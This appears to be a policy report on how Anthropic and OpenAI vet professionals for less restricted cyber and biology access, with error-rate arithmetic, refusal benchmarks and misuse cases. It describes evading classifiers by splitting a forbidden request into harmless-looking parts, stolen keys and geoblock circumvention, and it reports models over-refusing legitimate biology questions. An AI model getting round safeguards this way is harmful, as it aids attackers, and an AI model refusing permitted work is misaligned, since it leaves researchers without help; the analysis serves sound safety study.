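| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
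|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

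Companies hire penetration-testing firms to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. An established firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for a flaw with a CVE number or full membership of the forum that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol.

A smaller firm without such proof must have been a registered business for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a client reference, or a recent report or work agreement with the confidential parts removed. A new firm with two excellent testers would have to wait until it had been registered for a year, unless it had received credit for finding a flaw.

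Security teams that test their own company's systems can apply too. They must provide evidence of the company's security programme and the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Defense Access is the only tier individuals can apply for. They need a passport or other government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply if they have a paid account.

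Every applicant describes the work they want to do. Organisations must also attest that they protect their accounts from thieves. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a long code that works like a password, and anyone who steals the key can use the model as if they were the customer. Anthropic currently requires customers with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. From December 15 they won't be able to use such keys at all.

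The two higher tiers require more controls, including background checks on staff. The employer arranges these checks and tells Anthropic they are in place. Scientists who work with select agents, by contrast, must pass an FBI check before they get access.

Anthropic's first approval lets the testing firm use its new access only on its own code and systems. Because the firm's business is testing other people's systems, it also needs Anthropic to approve a second application, for external use. With that approval, the firm's staff may use the model for clients, but the clients may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers type their own instructions.

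Some activities remain forbidden in every tier:

- destroying data or devices on a large scale
- flooding a system with traffic until it stops working
- causing physical damage
- extortion
- interfering in elections

Anthropic also prohibits any request that states a malicious intent, but a criminal can get around this rule by not stating it. The biology safeguards stay on as well, because approval to study malware doesn't establish why a person wants to study biological viruses.

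An October version of Anthropic's guide, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), explains why the company might reject an organisation. The organisation's main business may have little to do with defence, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force the applicant to hand over its access. Microsoft had the same concern when it restricted what it shared with security companies in countries like China. Anthropic is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capabilities or use them for something else.

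For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. Members of Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for current models, so about 200 organisations will hold the widest permissions because Anthropic chose them before it had written the tier's requirements.

Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it. This helps now that heavy demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access beyond the two-week target. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The guide lists no way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

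It also sets no expiry date for approvals, whereas NIH and FBI approvals expire. Anthropic instead reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This could remove a dangerous user much sooner than an annual renewal would, if Anthropic notices the activity. Monitoring is less likely than a renewal to reveal that an approved tester has left the profession or that a firm has changed its business.

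### Giving defenders the results instead of the model

Anthropic has found a way to help some defenders with less vetting, by giving them patches or security alerts instead of direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model towards something harmful. A user who receives only a patch or an alert has far fewer chances to do that.

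Customers on the company's Enterprise plans can now use Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They choose some of their own code, and the model scans it in the background. The product then lists suspected flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. A person has to approve every repair. Customers can't ask Mythos to write an attack because the product has no place to type requests to the model.

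Similarly, a parent who rings a poison centre gets advice about one child instead of a database of toxic doses. This approach works less well when the result itself is dangerous. A list of flaws in a company's private code is mostly useful to that company, but many programs contain open-source parts that thousands of others also use. The same list could help someone attack those users, so the safety of the approach still depends on who receives the list.

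Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their own products. It set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source developers find and patch flaws. The credits cover use of the model, but volunteers still have to review the patches.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organisations, so a biologist without an employer can't apply alone. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their connection to the organisation and their authority to act for it. The proposed research must also fit the institution's mission. A children's hospital that wants to study a vaccine would have little trouble meeting that condition, but a property company would need to explain how the same study fits its mission.

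Approved organisations may use OpenAI's main models for the work described in their applications. This can include vaccine and treatment development, genome analysis, public health, biosafety and supervised teaching. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval or at any time after it. The terms set no renewal date, but organisations must report any material change to the information in their applications.

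The terms give the customer much of the responsibility for supervision. The form asks the organisation to confirm that it has ways for staff to report misconduct and "baseline insider risk controls", such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks "where appropriate". The organisation must also name a person who leads its response to insider threats and oversees how staff use the programme. That person's job resembles the responsible official's at a laboratory with select agents, although no government inspector checks whether they do it.

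The organisation must tell OpenAI about "any suspected or actual unauthorized access", misuse or breach of the terms within 24 hours. NIH sets the same limit for leaks of genetic data. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or for its business.

If someone using the organisation's access breaches the terms and harms another party, the organisation may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept this liability. The clause gives a university a strong reason to monitor its users, but cautious university lawyers may decide that getting a few biologists' questions answered isn't worth the risk.

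The insider controls are a sensible precaution after the anthrax letters, because a colleague is more likely than OpenAI to notice that someone has started behaving strangely. But the organisation vouches for its own controls by ticking boxes on a form, so the controls could vary in quality as widely as the suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents do.

OpenAI has two other routes for biologists. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI first reviews their governance, biosafety and security. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

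Anthropic's equivalent is newer. In August it was working with the US government on a way for life scientists to use Mythos models, and had enrolled its first participants. In September it introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which has two kinds of grant, Standard Use and High-risk Use. Approved professionals can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. A virologist whose questions Fable 5 keeps rerouting can apply to use Mythos instead.

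Having two grants of access makes sense because biologists' needs differ. The ordinary classifier applies both to someone designing an enzyme for washing powder and to someone studying how a virus evades antibodies, but only the second needs help with work that could contribute to a pandemic. If Anthropic offered a single level of access, its checks would be either too strict for the enzyme designer or too lax for the virologist.

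### Keeping records of what approved users do

Both companies also monitor people after admitting them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of breaking the rules, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close their accounts. In the Cyber Verification Program, it normally keeps users' data, and people review the alerts from its automated systems. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters.

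Many large companies dislike that trade. A bank's conversations with the model might contain its customers' details or describe a security flaw it hasn't fixed yet. Some of Anthropic's customers therefore have zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations.

Anthropic argues that it needs some record even of trustworthy customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months, including cases in which someone had stolen a business customer's login details. A thief using a bank's login appears to be the bank, so checking the bank's identity more thoroughly wouldn't help, but a sudden change in what the account is used for might reveal the theft.

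The company's answer is a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. The company developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn, but it still wasn't generally available in early December.

For now, organisations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention are also exempt from it when they use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work. Anthropic therefore keeps the fewest records on some of its least restricted customers. These are probably large organisations that it knows well, but a stolen login would be harder to notice in their accounts than in a volunteer's.

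Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the programme only if they have the exemption. Most security teams that use Claude through Bedrock must wait, even if they are well qualified.

### Who decides which defenders get the best tools?

On the day Anthropic announced Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described these programmes as a new centre of power. Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and equipment, but now they also need access to the best models, and Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it.

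This criticism has some merit. Glasswing's first members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which could already afford large security teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was giving early access to some of its own business partners. Anthropic had a good argument for choosing these companies, because their software runs on billions of devices and each repair protects many people. But a small company whose security software competes with Microsoft's might still wonder whether it would ever get the same access.

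When Anthropic decides whether a security firm may use Mythos to serve customers, it may be deciding about a competitor to its own product, Claude Security. There is no evidence that it has turned anyone down for that reason, but outsiders would struggle to find out, because it announces its decisions privately and hasn't named most Glasswing members. By contrast, applications to join the Linux distributions list are discussed in public, and NIH publishes the names of the researchers it approves. Anthropic may have a reason to be more secretive, since hackers could use a list of everyone with access to Mythos to choose whose accounts to steal.

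The companies reply that somebody has to choose who gets unrestricted access, because criminals would have it too if every customer did. They argue that if nobody had it, defenders would lose their head start and criminals might catch up by using models from elsewhere. Both companies also say they want to admit more people as their safeguards improve.

Anthropic has partly done so. In April, a volunteer who maintained a small open-source program had little chance of using its best model. By October, the same volunteer could apply for Defense Access with a passport and a paid account, and expect an answer within days. The complaint about kingmakers is now strongest for the two higher tiers and for work on behalf of customers, where Anthropic asks for more evidence and a firm could lose its business if it is refused.

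The US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, so a private company does not make the choice alone, but this may not reassure a power company in another country. The government can also interrupt access suddenly. An Amazon research report described ways to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and the concerns it raised led to temporary restrictions under American export controls. Access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped until Anthropic had worked with Amazon and the authorities to strengthen its protections, according to HLTH (2026). The models were available again by early July, but the interruption showed that a hospital relying on them for its defences could lose access without having done anything wrong.

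Defenders whom both companies refuse can still use open-weight models, which need no approval and which no outsider can switch off. In February, OpenAI expected such models to be widely available for security work soon, and the saponin test suggests that biologists already find them useful. As these models improve, the companies have less power over honest professionals and are less able to keep the same abilities from anyone else.

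## How often checks refuse professionals or admit the wrong people

A company that checks its users will sometimes refuse a virologist who needs help with a vaccine, and sometimes admit someone who wants to hurt people. Stricter checks usually admit fewer dangerous people but refuse more virologists. Refused virologists will complain, so the company can count those mistakes more easily than it can count the attackers it admits, who won't report the error.

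### Identity, affiliation, purpose and intent

Verifying someone can mean checking who they are, where they work, what they plan to do, or whether they mean harm. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order.

A passport and a live selfie are good evidence of who opened an account, but weaker evidence of who uses it afterwards. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

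A work email address or a call to a colleague can confirm an affiliation. Without such a check, people can claim any affiliation. One user in the report claimed to make equipment for the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer. Even a genuine affiliation shows only that an employer accepted the person, so it is about as reliable as the employer's own checks.

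Grant documents, ethics approvals and signed contracts are evidence of purpose. They record what someone has told others they will do, which a reviewer can compare with their later behaviour. But they can't show what else the person will do. Some users of NIH's genetic data, for example, went beyond the projects they had described.

No document can establish *intent*. A records search can find past crimes, and colleagues may notice threats or strange behaviour, but both are indirect evidence. Asking people doesn't settle it either, because a sincere answer can be wrong. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the other three checks would have admitted an attacker.

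### What typing "I am a toxicologist" is worth

A claim to be a professional is evidence of good intent only if honest people are more likely to make it than dangerous people are. Suppose half of the honest people who ask about a certain poison say they are toxicologists, and so do half of the people planning a murder. The assistant then can't use the claim to judge the danger. If only a tenth of the people planning a murder said so, the claim would cut the odds of danger to a fifth of what they were.

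That advantage wouldn't last, because once an assistant gave fuller answers to people who said they were toxicologists, others would learn to say it too. Anthropic similarly says that users who openly state a malicious aim tend to be unsophisticated, while more capable malicious users make requests that look beneficial.

When a user claims to be a professional, the assistant can use technical terms and skip the basics. But the claim is a poor reason to provide something that the company would refuse to give a stranger. It deserves somewhat more weight if the user has proved their identity, because they then have more to lose by lying.

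### Ten dangerous people in a million

Suppose a million people ask an assistant about a dangerous subject, and ten of them mean harm. A check stops 90% of those ten but also 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the check is probably more accurate than many real ones.

The assistant's check stops nine of the ten dangerous people, but it also turns away about 50,000 honest people, or roughly 5,600 for each dangerous person it stops. Anyone it refuses is therefore almost certainly harmless.

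The check may still be worth having. It reduces the share of dangerous people among those who get an answer from one in 100,000 to about one in 950,000. If each mistaken refusal wastes $20 of someone's time, the 50,000 refusals cost $1 million. The check is then worthwhile if the nine people it stops would have done more than about $111,000 of harm each, on average. The expected harm from an attempt to start a pandemic could easily exceed that, even with a small chance of success. But the check is less worthwhile if the nine can find the same answer in a textbook, or if some of the 50,000 are doctors with patients waiting.

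Now suppose the company keeps its ordinary safeguards for the public and checks only 3,000 applicants from institutions, with the same error rates. The result depends on whether dangerous people are unusually likely to apply. The table gives averages, so 0.03 dangerous people means about one in 33 groups of applicants would include one.

| | Whole public | 3,000 applicants, as risky as the public | 3,000 applicants, including three of the ten |
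|---|---|---|---|
| People who mean harm | 10 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Honest people turned away | 50,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Dangerous people stopped | 9 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| Dangerous people admitted | 1 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Honest people turned away for each dangerous person stopped | About 5,600 | About 5,600 | About 56 |

The main advantage of checking fewer people is that staff have time to correct mistakes. If each refusal takes an hour to review, one employee could review 150 in about four weeks but would need about 25 years to review 50,000.

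But checking a smaller group doesn't by itself make a refusal more likely to be right. If applicants are no more dangerous than the public, the company will usually turn away 150 people, none of them dangerous. A larger share of refusals will be right only if the programme disproportionately attracts dangerous people, which it might, since it offers help they can't get elsewhere. Admitting a dangerous person would also do more damage, because approved users have looser safeguards.

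The 150 refusals also don't include professionals who never applied. These professionals are among the other 997,000 people, who still face the ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic has measured error rates for a related task. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding and suggests how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A check with the 78% and 1% rates, applied to the million people in the example, would flag about eight of the ten dangerous people and 10,000 honest ones.

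The comparison is loose. Zhang and colleagues tested conversations instead of people, and they compared one AI system with another that may also have been wrong. A flag for review is also much milder than a refusal because the user already has the answer, but this means the flag can come too late if a single answer is dangerous.

### How often models refuse harmless biology questions

Two studies from July 2026 offer ways to measure refusals in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 questions by hand, and other experts reviewed each question three times and had to agree on including it. The questions fall into three groups:

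- **Catastrophe Avoidance** has 249 questions about a few extremely dangerous topics, such as how to obtain the worst pathogens. Models should refuse these.
- **Biomedical DURC** has 149 questions about methods that virologists use but others could misuse. Models should refuse these to the public and answer them for verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** has 144 harmless questions, including some about well-known facts on risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

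The questions vary in tone, length and the skill they imply, and some don't name the pathogen, so a model that relies only on alarming words should do badly. SecureBio has also set up a public tracker of how leading models respond over time.

A refusal rate alone can't identify mistakes. Refusing a question about virologists' methods is correct if a stranger asks it and wrong if a verified virologist does. BioTIER scores models as if the public were asking, so it counts every such refusal as a success. It measures false refusals only with the 144 harmless questions. Models should refuse almost three quarters of the full set, whereas most questions from real users are harmless. The test is good for comparing models, but it doesn't measure what share of biologists get turned away.

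Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tried to find out which part of a system causes a refusal. The company that provides the model may refuse a request, or a separate filter may add a warning to the answer, remove part of it or block it. Mahato expresses this as:

I = P + (1 − P) × D

The provider can refuse a request, and the filter can interfere with any answer the provider gives. The filter can't undo the provider's refusals, so adding one can't reduce the number of false refusals and may increase it.

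Mahato's first experiment used 562 public tasks, four models and six filters. On a set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Mahato allowed interference with at most 20% of legitimate questions, so neither Claude model could meet his limit with any filter. One filter, which judged only the answers, interfered with 97.7% of the legitimate questions.

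A model that never refuses a harmless question may also answer dangerous ones, so Mahato also measured how much more often a system interferes with dual-use questions than with harmless questions on the same topics. He tested six new combinations of models and filters, using ordinary laboratory tasks to measure the burden on honest users. The two combinations that met his criteria both used a Claude Opus model. Opus by itself refused the dual-use questions 55.3 percentage points more often than the matching harmless ones. One of the filters left that gap unchanged, and the other reduced it by 4.3 points.

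Both combinations then failed a harder test with 104 new pairs of questions, one harmless and one that a model should refuse. They still interfered more with the dangerous questions, but also with too many harmless ones. Mahato could rule out interference with more than 52% of harmless questions for one combination and 41% for the other, which is far from showing that either stayed below 20%.

The results probably differ because the harmless questions in the second test were closer to dangerous subjects. A safeguard can seem mild when tested on everyday biology and still seriously obstruct a virologist. Anthropic's 85% reduction in fallbacks is ambiguous for the same reason.

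Mahato's study used fixed sets of questions instead of requests from real users, and it relied on other researchers' judgements about which questions a model should refuse. He could not run a planned test with another provider because the model became unavailable. None of the AI judges he tried could reliably determine whether a warning or an edit had removed the dangerous part of an answer. The study therefore measures interference with questions but does not measure any gain in safety.

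Both studies test questions and not applicants, so they can't say how often a verification programme rejects a qualified scientist.

### The evidence in security and toxicology

The refusal rates for biology don't carry over to the other two professions. BioTIER includes questions about toxins, but it mainly covers biological weapons, and a doctor treating an overdose asks different questions. A fair test for toxicologists would use questions that poison centres actually receive and count answers too vague to help as failures.

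In 2024, researchers at Meta published a security test that included harmless requests resembling requests for help with a cyberattack. Many models answered most of these while still refusing most of the unsafe ones. But those models were much less capable than today's, and their makers had less reason to restrict them. Anthropic's description of its current safeguards suggests that security professionals now meet refusals frequently, although it doesn't measure how often.

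In *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco (2026) argues that security teams need to be able to adjust AI guardrails themselves to keep their advantage over attackers. One reason to take this seriously is that a refusal during a break-in delays the defender while the attacker carries on. A refusal rate that a university laboratory could tolerate might therefore be too high for a hospital's security team.

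### Five cases that nobody could settle

To count mistakes, a company has to know which users were dangerous, and sometimes it can't find out. Anthropic's September report describes five uses of Claude that worried the company:

- a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya virus, planned at a military institute
- early plans for research on how bird flu adapts to mammals
- a grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system
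- a collection of molecules from animal venoms, intended for developing painkillers and other medicines
- the redesign of several toxins for a national research programme

All five projects could lead to treatments as well as weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and said it was not claiming that they intended harm.

The safeguards blocked the requests for help with the chikungunya application. The bird flu researcher spent weeks with Claude but could use only weaker models, which Anthropic thinks gave limited help. Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it because the study's stated aim was to weaken a virus. The two toxin projects also went ahead mostly without interference, because the classifier was designed to keep known weapons from novices, not to screen new research by experts.

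We cannot say how many of these responses were mistakes without knowing the users' purposes. The safeguards withheld too much if the bird flu researcher was preparing for the next pandemic, but even the limited help they allowed was too much if the research was part of a weapons programme.

Anthropic banned the users' accounts. In the two toxin cases, it said it did so because the users were in regions where it doesn't offer its services. The regional restriction let it act without deciding what the scientists intended.

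Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the cases are weaker evidence than they may seem. He objects that the pathogens are current public health threats in various parts of the world, so "studying them is not suspicious on its own" (quoted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). He also points out that military institutes do defensive work. The US military, for example, studies infectious diseases that could affect its troops.

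This objection is strongest for the viruses and weaker for the redesign of toxins, although that can also produce medicines. Anthropic also relied on more than the subjects and the institutions. Some users had hidden who they were, and the researcher redesigning toxins had asked Claude to keep their identities vague in official progress reports. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools available for their research and careers.

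Anthropic's own figures give some support to his caution. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that refused everyone at those institutions would mostly refuse ordinary scientists. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say how many of the projects had notable potential for misuse.

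Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, institution and funding, and at other evidence about the country. A classifier that reads one conversation has almost none of this information. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion and argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced help with biology is through programmes for trusted users.

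Such a programme would give reviewers more evidence, but it probably wouldn't have settled these cases. At least some of the scientists seem to have had real employers and projects. A company's country restrictions would have excluded many of them before anyone considered their intentions. And a company reviewing thousands of applications can't investigate each one as thoroughly as Koblentz suggests.

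### 133 million exchanges without biological safeguards

The other failure involved people who had never gone through a verification programme. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and give feedback on them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026.

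About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that an attacker could probably have got one of these jobs.

The same fault prevented the system from recording the classifiers' warnings, so reviewers had no warnings to review. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and it searched everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written using Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

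That is reassuring about what happened, although the model may have missed a carefully worded request. It doesn't show that the vendors' screening worked, because the review could have found nothing even if they had hired at random. If one contractor in 100,000 meant harm, the same rate as for the public in the example, a group of 50,000 would more likely than not contain nobody dangerous.

Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the conversations. If a similar fault affected a customer with zero data retention, Anthropic might have no way to find out what users had asked.

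thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the company that the main concern is whether similar gaps exist elsewhere, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect many people. The same review describes a smaller incident in which a few contractors gained unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the logs and judged the risk to be low.

These failures complicate the earlier calculation, which assumed that everybody goes through the check. A check that stops 90% of the dangerous people who go through it stops none of those let in by an exemption, and raising the rate to 95% would not change that. By October, a volunteer who wanted access to Mythos models for security work had to show Anthropic a passport. Yet for eleven months, tens of thousands of contractors had used other Claude models without biological safeguards, after checks that Anthropic itself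 considered weak.

### Who is left out

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 applicants work at large institutions and 300 don't. If the company refuses 2% of the first group (54 people) and 32% of the second (96 people), it still refuses 150 people, or 5% overall, but applicants outside large institutions are 16 times as likely to be refused.

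A gap like this could arise without prejudice, because much of what reviewers look for is evidence of an established career, and a trustworthy student may have none. Students can work under a supervisor's approval, as they do with NIH's genetic data, but only if the supervisor applies and includes their project.

Small laboratories may have the right evidence but not enough staff to meet the conditions. OpenAI's biology programme requires supervision, which a university can assign to people who already do similar work. In a laboratory with four scientists, one would have to do it instead of research.

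Independent researchers can prove who they are but have no institution to vouch for them. In security, requiring an institution excludes some very capable people, and a public record of finding and fixing flaws can partly replace an employer's endorsement. The requirement is easier to justify in biology, because experiments with dangerous pathogens need a proper laboratory and someone to supervise its safety. That reason is weaker for a biologist who works only with a computer and published data.

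Scientists in excluded countries can't gain access by offering better evidence that their work is legitimate. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke anonymously to Gounder said the five cases were compatible with "legitimate researchers circumventing geoblocks" to get the same help as American and European scientists. If that is right, the exclusion also makes honest scientists harder to recognise, because researchers who have to hide their country and employer to use a model can't cite either as evidence of a legitimate purpose, and they look much like people hiding a harmful one.

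The exclusion also doesn't reliably keep out people who break the rules, so some of them get help that scientists who follow the rules go without. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that served many of these researchers, including those working on chikungunya, the platform's operator regained access within days.

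## Which professional practices fit AI assistants and which fail

An AI company that copies a rule from another profession also needs the conditions that make the rule work. Reviewers need enough time and few enough cases to think about each one. A microbiology editor has both, because worrying manuscripts are rare and a two-week delay usually hurts nobody. The manuscript also stays the same while a committee reads it. Rules about who gets access work best when an accountable institution vouches for the applicant and would suffer if it had been careless. Restricting a fact achieves little once the fact is public.

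An assistant that anyone can use meets almost none of these conditions. It answers millions of strangers within seconds, and it writes each answer only when someone asks. A programme for verified organisations meets some of the missing conditions, so a practice that fails with the public can still work with a hospital or a security firm.

| Practice | Condition it depends on most | Does an AI assistant meet it? | Verdict |
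|---|---|---|---|
| Registered institution with a responsible person | An accountable institution | Yes, for organisations | Fits, if someone inspects |
| Approval of each project, with renewal | Few cases | Yes, for professionals | Fits, if changes are quick |
| Tiers of content | A fixed text | Partly, since software must judge each new answer | Fits, if tiers follow the task |
| Logs and incident reports | An accountable institution | Yes, where the company keeps records | Fits well |
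| Human expert for hard cases | Few cases | Only if software selects them | Fits for a tiny share |
| Committee review of each answer | Few cases and time to deliberate | No | Fails |
| Redaction | A fixed text and a secret that isn't public | Rarely | Fails, except for some new data |
| Sharing labels | Accountable recipients | Not among the public | Fails outside contracts |
| Personal vouching | Few cases | No | Fails at scale |
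| Limited release as an embargo | A secret that isn't public | For some months | Fits briefly |

### Registered institutions and approved projects

Registering institutions suits an AI company because it lets the company deal with one university instead of 200 scientists. OpenAI's biology programme already requires a named supervisor. But the responsible official at a laboratory with select agents has to be on site and can look in the freezer. A scientist can question an AI model from home, and the supervisor won't know unless the company provides a record. The company should send the supervisor regular summaries of how staff use the model, and pause access if nobody holds the post.

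Somebody also has to check an organisation's claims about itself. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological safeguards, and Anthropic later judged many of those checks too weak. A company could pick one registered organisation in twenty each year and ask for proof of its background checks. That would cost much less than inspecting them all, and a careless organisation would still risk being caught.

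Approving each project is harder. An NIH committee approves the use of a particular dataset, whereas a biologist may ask an assistant about a virus, a statistical test and a grant application in one afternoon. Approval for using an assistant has to cover normal work and be easy to change. Institutions with select agents needed about four amendments each in 2024, and conversations change direction more easily than laboratory work does. If every change took weeks, applicants would learn to write descriptions vague enough to cover everything.

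A good description of the approved work is worth the trouble because the company can compare later requests with it. The company can learn little from a virologist's question about a dangerous virus, but it can learn more if her team is approved to study one family of viruses and suddenly starts asking about another. Yearly renewal would catch slower changes, which Anthropic's open-ended approvals for security work can miss.

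### Tiers that follow the task

Experts have proposed tiers for pathogen data and biological tools, which stay much the same after someone classifies them. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so a safety classifier has to assign the tier in seconds and will sometimes get it wrong.

Sorting requests by subject is the simplest method, and Anthropic used it when it sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. But toxicology includes both treating a child who has eaten berries and designing a new toxin. Poison centres sort requests by what the caller has to do next, and Anthropic moved in that direction in August when it let Fable 5 handle more clinical tasks. A dishonest person can describe any request as treatment, but they would mostly get an answer about treatment, which would be of fairly little use to them.

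Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's version of tiers, which limits models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses. They add that a developer could restrict users who often trigger its safety monitors. That would catch some clumsy attackers, but a virologist's routine work can also trigger the monitors often. Frequent alarms are much better evidence of misuse when an account has no approved reason to ask about viruses.

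### Records, and a few human experts

Keeping records is the easiest of these practices to transfer, because an assistant can store every exchange automatically, whereas a poison centre pays people to write up each call. Anthropic relied on such records when it searched its contractors' conversations.

Incident reporting depends on someone admitting the mistake. Laboratories have to report every release to the select agent programme, even if nobody falls ill, and the programme can use the reports to see where exposures happen. AI companies could similarly report stolen accounts and broken safeguards to an outside body before anybody gets hurt. Other companies could then check their own systems for the same fault. Constantin notes that Anthropic's August risk report downgraded the company's February verdict. The classifiers were still off for contractors in February, so the earlier assessment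 can't have properly accounted for that gap.

People can't read everything in those records. The contractors alone produced 133 million exchanges in eleven months. Reading them at one minute each would have taken about 1,300 people working full time, and a committee would need several people and much more than a minute for each exchange. Reading only the suspicious ones would still leave many cases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions on average triggered the new model's safeguards, but even 1% of the contractors' exchanges would have been 1.3 million cases.

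An AI company can afford to have human experts review only a very small share of exchanges. If software had referred one in every 10,000 of the contractors' exchanges to an expert, and each review had taken half an hour, four people could have done the work. An AI company therefore has to be far more selective than Britain's poison service, which refers about one call in 18 to a consultant. It should probably save its experts for disputed refusals and for the riskiest requests from verified users, where a good decision is worth waiting for.

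An assistant can also ask what happened and when, as a poison centre specialist does on the phone. This should improve its answers to honest people, but it is a poor test of honesty because a liar can try one story, see where it fails and start a new conversation with a better one. Poison centre staff would soon notice someone who kept ringing with new versions of the same patient.

### Redaction when a model can fill the gap

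The editors who removed a toxin's sequence from two papers in 2013 knew exactly what readers would be missing. An AI company that removes dangerous information from training data can't be as sure what its model will lack, because a capable model may be able to work it out from the remaining data.

Software provides the clearest evidence that AI models can reconstruct redacted information. Firefox's developers can publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, without explaining how to attack the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

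Biology may be different for now. The protein models trained without some viral families couldn't easily fill the gap from related viruses, and a laboratory measurement is harder to deduce than an attack that follows from a few lines of code. Withholding new experimental data can therefore still work, at least until somebody else does the experiment or a better model can predict the result. Removing a sentence from an assistant's answer is much less useful if the same assistant will supply the information later.

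A user can also ask for a forbidden answer in parts that look harmless. If a classifier flags each part 2% of the time, independently, someone who asks for ten parts has about an 82% chance of getting all ten without a flag. Making the classifier stricter would also block the many students and researchers who ask for only one part.

The better defence is to look at all of an account's requests together, which is another reason to keep records. But a patient person can spread their questions over several months, accounts or companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what a user has asked the other, and nobody else sees what the user has asked a model running on their own computer.

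### Labels and vouching among strangers

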